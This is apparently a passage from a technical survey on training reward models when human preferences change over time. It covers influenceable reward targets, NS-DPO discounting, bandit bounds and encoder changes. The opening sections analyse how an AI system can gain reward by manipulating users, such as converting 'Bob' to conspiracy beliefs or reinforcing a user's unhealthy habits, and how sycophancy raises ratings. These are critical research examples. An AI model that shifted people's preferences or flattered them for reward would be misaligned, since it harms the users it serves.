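If the true weights θ can change, the developer has to decide which θ the guarantee is about. θ could describe what people preferred when they gave the labels, what they prefer now, what they would prefer after careful thought, or what they would prefer if the system had never influenced them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how much depends on this decision. It extends the usual mathematical model of sequential decisions so that a person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the AI system does. In its main example, Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories and doesn't want the system to show him any. If it showed him some anyway, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more.

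Before his preferences change, Bob gives each piece of conspiracy content −100 points. Afterwards, he gives it +100. Suppose the system shows him such content three times and his preferences change after the first. If each showing is scored by his preferences at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system should convert him. If all three are scored by his original preferences, the total is −300, so it should leave him alone.

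Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets. The table shows what each one recommends if Bob starts out without the belief.

| Target | Whose judgement counts | Recommendation for Bob | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Convert him, if there are at least three steps | It can pay to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Convert him, even with one step | It ignores every earlier objection |
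| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone | It can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | Leave him alone | It gives up on helping people develop better preferences than they otherwise would |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must not alter how their preferences develop | Leave him alone | It may allow little more than doing nothing |
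| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Some harmful influence pays off immediately, and the system can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Depends on the version | Someone has to justify the choice |
| Unambiguous improvement (ParetoUD) | Every version the person could become; all must find the result at least as good as inaction | Leave him alone | Often only inaction qualifies |

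Six of the eight can leave Bob alone, but a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that the problem isn't easy to avoid. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life. A system that follows his initial preferences encourages him to become one and keeps doing so after he becomes unhappy. The natural-shift target has the same problem, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the system. Ignoring later preferences therefore doesn't remove the incentive to change them.

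If a developer trains a reward model once and keeps using it, the model continues to represent earlier preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the initial-reward target. In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user who approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot then keeps encouraging those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

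Using current preferences seems more respectful of people who have changed their minds, and a developer can measure them by collecting new labels. But new labels can also record the system's influence. If Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will sincerely choose conspiracy content in every new comparison. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodic retraining may therefore fail to undo a lock-in. Methods that estimate current preferences from recent labels would track Bob's change accurately but wouldn't show whether it was legitimate.

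**Considered preferences** allow for mistakes and hasty judgements. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people often revised their first ratings of a language model's answers after acting on them, especially for accuracy and relevance. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated more sycophantic models higher. Each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, after adjusting for response length and three other traits. They warn that sycophancy could be harmful in the long run, which immediate ratings can't measure.

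If immediate and considered preferences differ, collecting more immediate labels doesn't help. Suppose people's first impressions follow the weights (1, 2), but they would judge the answers by (2, 1) after using them. A model trained on first impressions will approach (1, 2) and rank the long response B above the accurate response A, however many labels the developer collects. Collecting labels after people have used the answers would address this, but it takes longer, and later judgements aren't always better. Final reward also relies on retrospective judgement, and it gives the system the strongest incentive to convert Bob.

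Considered preferences are hard to recognise in the kidney choices. Many participants came to rely on fewer features, which Keswani and colleagues explain in two ways. Participants may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. The choices alone fit both explanations, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons. Reasons are imperfect evidence too, since the participants with the most consistent answers named more features as important than they appeared to use.

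Targeting uninfluenced preferences would exclude the system's influence on Bob, but it would also exclude the influence of a good teacher or therapist. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence can be the whole purpose of an educational assistant. They don't claim to have found a target that works in every case.

Preferences that a system has not influenced are also hard to observe. A developer would need labels from similar people who have not used the system, ideally with access assigned at random. People who have never used any language model are becoming rare. In the group that Kirk and colleagues followed, their share fell from 19.4% in 2023 to 2.1% in 2025.

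## Estimating current preferences from labels collected over time

Suppose that labellers have compared A and B over 100 time steps, with the same number of labels in each. During the first 80 steps they chose A with probability 0.8, and during the last 20 with probability 0.2. A developer who pools all the labels will estimate the probability of A at

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

More labels from the same period only make this figure more precise. A reward model trained on these labels will rank A above B, even though labellers now choose B 80% of the time.

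The developer can give older labels less weight. Labels from the newest step have weight 1, and the weight is multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step back in time. (This γ is unrelated to the γ in Zhu and colleagues' error bound.) With γ = 0.95, the last 20 steps receive about 65% of the total weight, and the estimate falls to 0.41, which puts B ahead but still overstates the appeal of A.

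Discounting also makes the estimate noisier. The effective number of steps is the number of equally weighted steps that would give the same chance error. It equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.

| Discount factor γ | Estimated probability of A | Effective number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooling) | 0.68 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.63 | 92 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 39 |
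| 0.9 | 0.27 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 9 |

The best value of γ depends on how many labels are collected per step. With one label per step, the typical error is about 0.12 at γ = 0.9 and 0.13 at γ = 0.8, because the estimate at γ = 0.8 uses so few labels. With 100 labels per step, chance matters much less, and the typical error is about 0.07 at γ = 0.9 and 0.02 at γ = 0.8.

### A Bradley–Terry model with dates

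Son and colleagues turn this idea into a training method. They start from a time-varying Bradley–Terry model, in which the reward depends on the time t as well as on the prompt and response:

P_t(A over B) = σ(r(x, A, t) − r(x, B, t))

The developer wants the reward at the present time T. The method therefore fits one reward function r to all the labels, with a loss that discounts the older ones:

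L = Σ γ^(T − t_i − 1) × [−log σ(r(x_i, chosen) − r(x_i, rejected))]

Here t_i is the time when a labeller made comparison i. The loss gives older labels less weight as evidence of current preferences, but it does not model how preferences changed. With γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight in about 14 steps and keeps 0.6% of it after 99 steps.

A developer could train an ordinary reward model with this loss. Son and colleagues instead apply its weights to the DPO loss and call the result non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO). NS-DPO takes no more compute to run than DPO.

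The method estimates present preferences, but it can't be used to determine whether the change that led to them was genuine. Son and colleagues point out that a developer could also estimate preferences at an earlier date by giving labels less weight the further they are from that date, whether before or after it.

### The variation budget and the two kinds of error

A guarantee needs some limit on how much preferences can change. Son and colleagues don't assume any particular pattern of change, but they limit the total distance that the true weights move:

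‖θ_2 − θ_1‖ + ‖θ_3 − θ_2‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B_T

This limit is the variation budget. In the toy model, moving from (2, 1) to (1, 2) in a straight line uses 1.41 of the budget, whether labellers change their minds overnight or over 50 steps. Changing back the same way uses another 1.41, even though their weights end up where they started.

The proof separates the errors caused by chance from those caused by change. Let p_t be the probability of choosing A when the labeller answered, and p_T the probability now. Then

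label − p_T = (label − p_t) + (p_t − p_T)

The difference between the label and p_t averages to zero, as in the proof for constant preferences, and produces the learning error. The difference between p_t and p_T, which was 0.46 for A and B in the earlier example of changing weights, doesn't average to zero. It produces the tracking error, which discounting reduces.

The analysis covers log-linear policies, whose log probabilities are linear in fixed features apart from a normalising term. Leaving out constants and a regularisation term, Son and colleagues bound the error in the weights by

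√((d + log(1/δ)) / n) + B_T √(d/n) / (T (1 − γ)^(3/2))

They measure this error in a version of the Σ-norm that discounts old comparisons too. A smaller γ reduces the tracking error, but it also shrinks the covariance matrix, so the same error in this norm can do more damage to the policy. The conversion adds a factor of order √(T(1 − γ)). As a compromise, they set

γ = 1 − √(B_T / (dT))

The policy's loss is then of order d · B_T^(1/2) · n^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. With constant preferences, the usual rate is n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times.

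Those comparisons must also span a longer period, because the theorem assumes a limited number of labels per time step. If preferences keep changing at the same speed, B_T grows in proportion to T and the bound gets larger. The theorem guarantees an accurate estimate only if changes become rare relative to the length of the record.

More seriously, the theorem can't hold for every change that the budget allows. Suppose that labellers' preferences stay the same throughout data collection, and then at time T either remain the same or reverse. The stored labels look the same in both cases, so any method will produce the same policy, and that policy must do badly in at least one of them. Yet the bound falls towards zero as n grows, because the reversal uses only a fixed amount of the budget.

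The gap seems to be in the tracking part of the proof, where Son and colleagues average over time steps. Averaging works when the change is spread evenly over the period, but not when it is concentrated at the end. The guarantee is more plausible if preferences drift gradually, or if they changed long enough ago that labellers have given many answers since.

### Experiments with constructed drift

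Son and colleagues first tested the method on simulated labels with eight features and 16 possible responses. There were 20 comparisons in each of 100 time steps. The true weights stayed at (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) for 33 steps, rotated to (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) over the next 33, and then stayed there. Both vectors have length 2 and the rotation is a quarter circle, so the weights travel a distance of π, or about 3.14. The formula gives

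γ = 1 − √(3.14 / (8 × 100)) ≈ 0.94

In practice, the choice of γ hardly mattered. NS-DPO ranked more than 80% of the test pairs correctly for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97, while ordinary DPO did clearly worse. DPO trained only on labels from the last 33 time steps reached similar accuracy but needed more training steps. However, old labels were easy to do without in this experiment, because preferences didn't change during the last 34 time steps and there were enough recent labels to learn the new weights.

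In their language-model experiments, Son and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with low-rank adaptation. One dataset came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from several countries. The labels followed US opinion for the first 33 steps, then shifted gradually to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. They kept only responses for which the two countries' probabilities differed by at least 0.2. On new questions, NS-DPO matched the second country's preferences in more than 60% of cases, compared with about 55% for the methods that ignore time. Adding the time step to the prompt made no meaningful difference.

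Son and colleagues also ran a test on 10,000 comparisons, with labels from one reward model, PairRM, up to a certain time step and from another, ArmoRM, afterwards. They varied the date of the switch and the share of pairs on which the two models disagree. NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by as much as 20 percentage points when the switch came late and the models disagreed on most pairs, but the two methods did about equally well when the models disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer. With a switch at step 81, the new labels cover the last 20 of 100 steps, as in the example with A and B, so γ = 0.95 gives them about 65% of the weight.

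A third dataset used Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, with labels that switched from a score for helpfulness to a score for safety. Here Son and colleagues set

γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − t_cp)

where t_cp is the step at which the labels changed. If the change comes at step 80, γ is 0.77. The formula leaves labels from before the change with at most about 1% of the weight of the newest ones, but a developer would have to know when the change happened.

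They also report a gain of more than 10 points over DPO when the labels changed gradually from helpfulness to safety. Their formula for this drift appears to have its weights the wrong way round. Under the formula as printed, the labels jump to pure safety at step 33, drift back towards helpfulness until step 66, and then jump to safety again. This is probably a misprint, but if the experiment used that formula, it tested two sudden changes with a gradual reversal between them.

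The researchers constructed the drift in all these tests. The survey answers came from real people, but the researchers created the shift from US to German opinion over 100 steps. Son and colleagues tried the obvious alternative of throwing away old labels only in the simulation, not with a language model. So the results show that discounting works when later labels and the test set follow the same new rule. It remains unclear how much discounting would help with labellers whose preferences change by a few percentage points.

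### Sliding windows and the theory of bandits

A sliding window gives the last w steps full weight and the rest none. With the labels on A and B, a window of 20 steps gives the correct estimate of 0.2. A window of 30 steps includes ten old steps and gives 0.4.

Much of the theory on windows comes from bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses an option and learns from the result. The algorithm's regret is the total reward it loses compared with some standard. If the best option changes, it is misleading to use a standard that always picks the same option. *ANACONDA* (2022) illustrates this with two options whose rewards swap halfway through. An algorithm that always picks the first option does as well overall as one that always picks the second, so it has almost no regret against either, even though it makes the wrong choice in half of all rounds. Dynamic regret instead compares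 each choice with the best option at that moment.

*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018), by Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, analyses a sliding window for rewards that are linear in d features. Apart from constants and logarithms, its bound on the dynamic regret over T steps comes from balancing

dT/√w + w B_T

A longer window reduces the chance error, dT/√w, but includes more outdated results, which increases the error from drift, w B_T. The two errors are equal when w = (dT/B_T)^(2/3), and the regret is then of order d^(2/3) B_T^(1/3) T^(2/3). For the simulated drift of Son and colleagues, this gives a window of about 40 steps.

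The formula for the window w requires knowing the budget B_T. *Hedging the Drift* (2019), a longer version of the same work, also covers the case where B_T is unknown, with regret that still grows with T at the same rate. One way to do this is to leave B_T out of the formula, but the bound then grows in proportion to B_T rather than to its cube root.

The original proof contains a mistake, which *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) corrects. Drift in the true weights can affect the estimated weights much more than the proof allows. In the toy model, suppose the labellers' weights change from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1). Before the change they judge pairs with the feature difference (1, 1), and afterwards pairs with the difference (1, 0.9). The true reward difference is 3 in both cases. With unlimited labels, the only weights that fit are (3, 0), so the estimated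 weight on length is 0. A change of 0.1 in one weight has caused errors of 0.9 and 1 in the estimates of the current weights.

The corrected bound is of order d^(7/8) B_T^(1/4) T^(3/4). The window it implies is also much shorter, about nine steps for the simulated drift instead of 40. No method can achieve a better rate than d^(2/3) B_T^(1/3) T^(2/3), and the paper leaves open whether any method based on forgetting can reach it.

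Binary labels make the problem harder, because the logistic function is nearly flat when one option is much better than the other. Faury, Russac and colleagues (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift*, study a class of models that includes the logistic one. They found that earlier work had overlooked a consequence of drift. Labels from different times can push the estimate beyond the limit on the size of the true weights, where the function may be flatter than the proof allows. Their algorithm therefore moves the estimate back within the limit, using a method that accounts for the drift. Son and colleagues use this step in their analysis.

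Dueling bandits, in which the algorithm picks pairs from K options, are the closest match to preference data. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2021) gives algorithms and matching lower bounds on regret for two measures of change: the number of switches, S, and the total change in the preference probabilities, V. When preferences form a cycle, no option beats all the others, so *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) scores each option by a weighted average of its chances of winning against the rest.

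The table compares the rates. The last column shows how many times longer the algorithm must run to halve its average regret per step if the total amount of change stays the same.

| Setting | Dynamic regret over T steps | Time to halve the average |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rewards, corrected window analysis | d^(7/8) B_T^(1/4) T^(3/4) | 16 times |
| Generalised linear rewards, with a condition on the shape of the set of options | B_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 8 times |
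| Generalised linear rewards, general case | B_T^(1/5) T^(4/5) | 32 times |
| Dueling bandits, S switches | √(SKT), which is optimal | 4 times |
| Dueling bandits, total change V | V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3), which is optimal | 8 times |
| Dueling bandits, weighted average of wins | At least V^(1/4) K^(1/2) T^(3/4) + K^(2/3) T^(2/3) | At least 8 times; 16 when the first term dominates |

These results don't carry over directly to stored comparisons. A bandit algorithm selects each query, so it can test whether an option that used to be bad has become good, but a developer with a finished dataset can't run that test. Regret is also summed over the whole period, so an algorithm that misses a change in the last few steps incurs little extra regret, even though those steps may matter most for a reward model that goes into use at time T.

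### Restarts and change detection

A developer can restart the algorithm at regular intervals, such as every 25 steps, and discard everything it has learned. At step 100, a developer who last restarted after step 75 would have five steps of old labels on A and B and 20 steps of new ones, which gives an estimate of 0.32. A restart right after step 100 would leave no labels. Restarts are simple, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on when in the cycle the developer needs it.

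Restarting only when something has changed would be better. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data* (Li, Wang and Rinaldo, 2022) studies Bradley–Terry preferences that stay constant between jumps. Its algorithms use dynamic programming to find the best way to divide the record without trying every division.

A common version of this approach adds a fixed penalty for each additional segment. With one label on A and B per time step, and observed shares equal to the true probabilities, fitting a single probability to all 100 steps gives a total loss of about 62.7. Splitting the record after step 80 lowers the loss to about 50.0, so the algorithm will split there if the penalty is below 12.6. If the probability had changed only from 0.73 to 0.65, the same split would lower the loss by about 0.2. With so few labels, a penalty low enough to allow that split would also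 allow many splits caused by chance.

Li, Wang and Rinaldo prove that their methods locate the changes more accurately as data accumulate. The rate of improvement depends on the size and spacing of the changes. *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates* (2024) considers comparisons accompanied by measured characteristics, which is closer to a reward model with features.

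When change detection works, it wastes fewer labels than discounting, because every label collected since the last change keeps its full weight. If nothing has changed, the developer keeps all the labels. The method suits abrupt changes, such as new instructions or a new AI labeller, better than slow cultural change, which has no single date to detect.

### Comparing within short periods and adapting to context

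Sometimes people's standards change but their order of preference doesn't. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people score an agent's behaviour in real time. Suppose a person scores two attempts 60 and 70, then becomes stricter and scores two better attempts 40 and 50. Comparing scores across time would wrongly favour the early attempts. *Pref-GUIDE* therefore compares only scores from the same short window, assuming that the person's standard is roughly constant within it. It also ignores differences of less than 5% of the scale.

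A window with ten scores yields 45 comparisons, which aren't independent. The method keeps old comparisons, so a general rise or fall in the scores does no harm. But if the person came to prefer what they had disliked, old and new comparisons would contradict each other, and the developer would again need to discount the old comparisons or detect the change.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) avoids retraining by giving the model examples of a person's recent choices as part of its input, from which it infers the reward. Binary choices alone are not enough to identify the reward parameters in this setting, so the method also uses response times. People tend to answer faster when one option is clearly better, so a quick answer can suggest a large difference in reward. Labelling software would have to record these times, and they could be misleading if a labeller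 is tired or distracted.

Preferences may also change with circumstances rather than with time. In *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), an agent maintains a probability distribution over preference weights that shift with the context. For example, someone might want short answers at work and long ones at home, so an old label collected in the current context could be more useful than one collected yesterday in a different context. The work concerns agents that balance several objectives over time, not reward models for text.

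*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy to perform well under a range of possible preference shifts. This method doesn't need dated labels, but it also doesn't estimate what people want now. As with the robust reward model in the earlier example, training for a possible reversal can leave the policy with no preference between A and B.

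Better tests would help to choose between these approaches. *AIF-Gen*, a platform for generating synthetic preference data, lets researchers change the prompts, the preferences or both, abruptly or gradually. They can check whether a method responds to changed preferences or only to new kinds of prompts. But synthetic data can't show how quickly real labellers change. Keswani and colleagues collected repeated choices about kidney patients, which would allow a test with real, dated answers. Predictions from earlier sessions became only slightly less accurate over time, however, so the gain from discounting older labels would probably be small.

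### What the developer still has to know

NS-DPO drops the assumption that one θ produced all the labels, but its guarantee needs several other conditions.

| Assumption | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| The features and the reference model stay fixed | A new encoder gives the same response different features, so the distance between old and new weights no longer measures a change in preferences |
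| Every label has a date | A merged dataset records only when its developers released it |
| The developer knows the budget B_T | The labels are too noisy to show how far preferences moved |
| Every time step has labels, and none has too many | Labelling stops for six months and resumes with a large batch |
| The kinds of prompts and responses don't change over time | Early comparisons are about recipes and later ones about code |
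| The responses vary in every feature direction | Responses differ in length but hardly in accuracy |

The date of a label doesn't show how long the labeller held that opinion. People may revise a judgement after acting on an answer, as in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, so even a recent label can be out of date within days.

Estimating the budget from the labels is difficult because errors in the estimated weights can be mistaken for changes in preferences. Suppose that preferences never change, and that a developer estimates the weights separately in each of 100 steps, with an independent error of length 0.1. Successive estimates then typically differ by about 0.14, so the estimated total distance is about 14, although the true distance is zero. With eight features, the formula for γ would give 0.87, which would leave the developer with the equivalent of about 14 steps of labels, even though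 all 100 were still valid.

A more practical approach is to set aside the newest labels and check which γ gives the best predictions of them. For example, a developer can train with several values of γ on the first 95 steps and test on the last five, without knowing B_T. This shows which rate of forgetting would have worked recently, but the next change may be faster or slower. It also assumes that the newest labels should be trusted over older ones.

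### When forgetting makes the estimate worse

Son and colleagues found no loss from discounting when preferences stayed constant, and concluded that NS-DPO does no harm if the drift is too small to matter. But their test had 10,000 comparisons, which with γ = 0.95 still carry as much information as about 3,900 equally weighted ones. The loss would be more noticeable in a smaller dataset. With one label on A and B per step and a constant probability of 0.8, discounting raises the standard error from 0.04 to about 0.06.

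Discounting old labels harms estimates more on rare topics. If all the legal comparisons date from the first ten steps, each has at most about 1% of the weight of a new comparison, even if nobody has changed their mind about legal answers. The reward model then has little evidence on legal questions, and a pessimistic policy would score legal answers lower as a result. A developer could use a separate discount factor for each topic, but would then need enough recent labels on each topic to choose that factor.

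Discounting can also turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. Suppose labellers never changed their minds about A and B, but a fault in the labelling software swapped the two responses during the last 20 steps. The recorded labels are the same as in the original example, but the true probability of choosing A is still 0.8. The pooled estimate of 0.68 is too low but ranks A first, while the discounted estimate of 0.41 ranks B first. Change detection would find when the fault began, but a developer who assumed that preferences had changed would keep the faulty labels and discard the correct ones.

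The same numbers apply if labellers really did prefer B for 20 steps and then returned to A. For example, people might want brief answers during an emergency and detailed ones again afterwards. A developer who has kept the old labels and a record of the circumstances can use them again when the old preference returns. With γ = 0.95, a model that weights labels by age alone would need about seven steps of new labels before its estimate for A rose clearly above 0.5, and many more before it approached 0.8.

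## When the encoder and the labellers change together

Discounting old labels requires the encoder's features to stay fixed, and fitting a new reward head to a new encoder requires the old labels to still be correct. Developers who repeatedly train reward models may meet neither condition, because each round can introduce a newer language model as the encoder, responses from a newer policy, and labels that people gave under newer instructions.

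### Repeated rounds of training

Collecting feedback in rounds predates its use with chatbots. *Pref-GUIDE* cites reinforcement learning work from 2017 in which people judged new batches of behaviour as the agent learned. It also cites a survey from the same year on the instability that can result when the behaviour and the feedback both shift.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how they developed 15 versions of a social chatbot at Meta for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each round they sampled recent conversations, had annotators compare responses, retrained the reward models and used them to train the next version. They report keeping the annotation guidelines largely consistent but changing some questions as new features and failures appeared. For example, they adjusted the guidelines after version 12 overused emojis, so annotators could label the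 same emoji-filled response differently before and after the change.

The table shows how often their reward models agreed with annotators on comparisons from existing conversations. Each model learned from all the data up to the date in its row.

| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
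| 18 October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model did little better than chance on the October batch. New kinds of responses or a change in how annotators judged responses could explain this. The December model predicts all four batches about equally well, which suggests that the old and new labels rarely contradict each other. But a large network could also learn one rule for older responses and another for newer ones. To find out whether annotators' judgments changed, Meta would need to have some of the September comparisons labelled again in December.

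All these reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B, so the rounds didn't include a new base model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also starts every reward model from a single base model. Base models can change several times a year. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Heirloom*, count at least three changes to the language model on Apple's devices between mid-2025 and June 2026.

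*HPSv3++* (2026) updates HPSv3, a reward model for generated images, by changing both the encoder and the preference data. It replaces the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B with the newer Qwen3-VL-8B and trains on 191,466 new comparisons, for which annotators judged separately how well an image followed the prompt and how good it looked.

### Do people become stricter as the model improves?

A better model may change how people judge it. *Pref-GUIDE* hypothesises that people who watch an agent learn reward it for exploring at first, then expect it to pursue its goal. If so, the same behaviour would score high early on and low later.

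Their evidence comes from 50 people who scored agents in three games for five or ten minutes each. The researchers ran short clips of the agents' behaviour through a pretrained image encoder, plotted similar clips close together and coloured each clip by its score. Neighbouring clips often had very different scores, though this was less clear in the bowling game. For one participant, they also matched clips with near-identical ones at least 100 time steps away and again found very different scores.

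These plots show that the scores were inconsistent, but not that people became stricter. The colours represent scores rather than time, and inattention could produce the same pattern. Each clip also covers only three consecutive observations. An agent that walks into a corner may be searching sensibly the first time but wasting time the second, so identical clips can deserve different scores under a constant standard. A direct test would check whether the scores of similar clips fall over time, and how much larger that fall is than the variation within a few seconds.

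Agents also did better when the reward model learned only from comparisons between clips within the same five seconds. This fits the hypothesis, but clips from the same few seconds also share more context, which makes them easier to compare.

An earlier experiment gives stronger evidence that people judge behaviour relative to what came before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog with pre-programmed behaviour. The dog behaved badly, passably or well in the first two episodes, depending on the group. Whether people praised or criticised the same action in the final episode depended on how the dog had behaved earlier.

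A stricter standard that lowers every score equally doesn't affect comparisons, which change only if labellers start to weigh qualities differently. For example, once nearly every answer is accurate, labellers might pay more attention to length. A new base model could then change the labels in the same round.

### Why head weights can't measure the change

Suppose a developer fits a head in each round and wants to know how far preferences have moved. New weights can offset any invertible change M in the features, as when a developer refits the head after a rotation:

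[(M⁻¹)ᵀθ] · [Mφ] = θ · φ

A developer can't tell from the labels which of these equivalent descriptions is right. The table shows the weights that a developer would find with unlimited labels in the earlier example, where the encoder swaps accuracy and length.

| What changed | Encoder output | Weights | Probability of choosing A | Distance from the old weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (accuracy, length) | (2, 1) | 0.73 | 0 |
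| Encoder | (length, accuracy) | (1, 2) | 0.73 | 1.41 |
| Preferences | (accuracy, length) | (1, 2) | 0.27 | 1.41 |
| Both | (length, accuracy) | (2, 1) | 0.27 | 0 |

When only the encoder changes, the weights change even though everyone's preferences stay the same. The weights stay the same when the encoder changes and most labellers also switch to preferring B. The variation budget used in non-stationary DPO adds up distances like those in the last column, so the same budget can represent different amounts of preference change under different encoders. If the encoders output different numbers of features, the distance is undefined.

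The budget also depends on the scale of the features. If a new encoder shrinks the features to a tenth of their size, the true weights and the budget become ten times as large. In the simulation with eight features and 100 time steps, the formula for the discount factor would then give about 0.80 instead of 0.94. The developer would keep the equivalent of about nine steps of labels instead of 31, even though preferences had changed in the same way.

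Recommender systems have a similar problem. Many predict a rating from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Rotating both vectors together does not change this product, so a retrained model can make the same predictions with different vectors. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) rotates the vectors of each retrained model to match those of a fixed reference version. *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* (2025) uses a similar transformation to keep the meaning of each dimension consistent after retraining. A developer could align two text encoders this way before comparing their heads, but this would not restore distinctions that the new encoder has lost.

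A developer who has kept the texts can estimate current preferences more simply by running every stored comparison through the new encoder and then discounting the old labels as before. The weights for all time steps then refer to the same features. The new features must be able to express the preferences of every period, and the developer must choose the budget again in the new encoder's units.

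### Comparing predicted preferences

To measure how much preferences have changed, a developer can compare probabilities instead of weights. Take a fixed set of comparisons, and let p and p′ be the old and new models' predicted probabilities that people choose the first response. The distance between the models is

D = √(average of (p′ − p)²)

Multiplying the features by M and adjusting the weights to match doesn't affect D. For A and B, D is zero when only the encoder changes, and 0.46 when preferences change, whichever encoder the developer uses. Summing D over successive rounds gives a budget whose units stay the same. The budget V for dueling bandits similarly limits the total change in preference probabilities.

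With a fixed encoder, the new measure follows from the old one. The slope of the logistic function is never more than 1/4, so

D ≤ ¼ ‖θ′ − θ‖_Σ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences in the fixed set. A small movement of the weights therefore guarantees a small D. The reverse is false, because the weights can move a long way in directions that the set doesn't cover. This is why D can't simply replace the budget in the proof by Son and colleagues, which limits the distance between weights.

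Poor coverage can also hide a real change in preferences. If every comparison in the set resembles A against B, a change in the weights from (2, 1) to (3, 2) gives a D of zero but reverses the order of the long answers C and D from the earlier example. The set should therefore include the kinds of responses that users now receive.

D also understates changes between responses that are already far apart. If one response's lead over another grows from 5 to 8 points, the predicted probability that it is preferred rises by less than one percentage point. In reinforcement learning with a KL coefficient of 1, the same change makes the optimal policy's odds of writing that response rather than the other about 20 times higher.

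D compares two models, not two groups of people. The encoder that outputs only the sum of accuracy and length predicts 0.5 for A and B, so replacing the original encoder with it gives a D of 0.23 even though the labellers' preferences stay the same. To find out whether their preferences have changed, the developer needs new labels on old comparisons.

### A test with two encoders and two sets of labels

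Suppose a developer sets aside some old comparisons for testing and asks current labellers to judge them again. The developer trains one reward model on each encoder, using the original training labels for both, and checks how often each model agrees with the old and new test labels. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old encoder | 74% | 66% |
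| New encoder | 77% | 65% |

The old encoder predicts the old labels with 74% accuracy. Changing only the encoder raises accuracy by 3 points, and changing only the labels lowers it by 8. With both changes, accuracy is 65%, which is 4 points below the 69% (74 + 3 − 8) expected if the two effects were additive, so the interaction is −4 points. A developer who tested only on old labels would adopt the new encoder, although it is slightly worse than the old one at predicting what people want now (65% against 66%).

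The interaction comes entirely from comparisons whose label changed. Let s be the share of such comparisons, and let b and b′ be the shares of them on which the old-encoder and new-encoder models match the old label. Then

interaction = −2s (b′ − b)

If labels changed on 20% of the comparisons, the table implies that b is 70% and b′ is 80%. The new encoder reproduces the outdated labels better, and each additional match with an old label counts twice because it is also an error on the new one.

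The test should use the same comparisons in all four cells. If the new labels came with new responses, the developer could mistake a change in the responses for a change in preferences. The effect of changing the encoder could also depend on the responses, since Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model.

**Noise.** Some labels change by chance even when preferences don't. If people choose one response with probability 0.89 in both rounds, their answers differ about 20% of the time. This noise doesn't change expected accuracy as long as it is the same in both rounds. But suppose a third of the new answers are random because labellers are tired. The old-encoder model's accuracy then falls from 74% to 66%, as in the table, and the new-encoder model's from 77% to 68%. Noise alone would produce a label effect of −8 points and an interaction of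 −1 point. Random answers shrink the new encoder's advantage but can't reverse it, so without sampling error they can't explain the new-encoder model's 65%.

To measure the noise, the developer needs people to judge some comparisons twice within each round. If two independent answers normally match 80% of the time, they would match only about 63% of the time if a third of all answers were random. If preferences had changed but people were as consistent as before, the rate would stay near 80%. The developer has to plan these repeats before anything changes, because they can't be added to the old round afterwards.

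Nie and colleagues show that label noise can hide much of a reward model's improvement. Training raised a model's accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% when they tested it against one annotator's label per comparison, and from 66.8% to 71.0% on comparisons where three annotators agreed. But a developer who tests only on unanimous comparisons may miss changes in preferences, because small changes mostly affect close comparisons.

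The test also needs enough comparisons. If the two models disagree on a fifth of the comparisons with changed labels, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.9 points with 2,000 comparisons and 2.8 points with 200. Accuracy also varies between random seeds, as it did in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, so the developer should train several models on each encoder.

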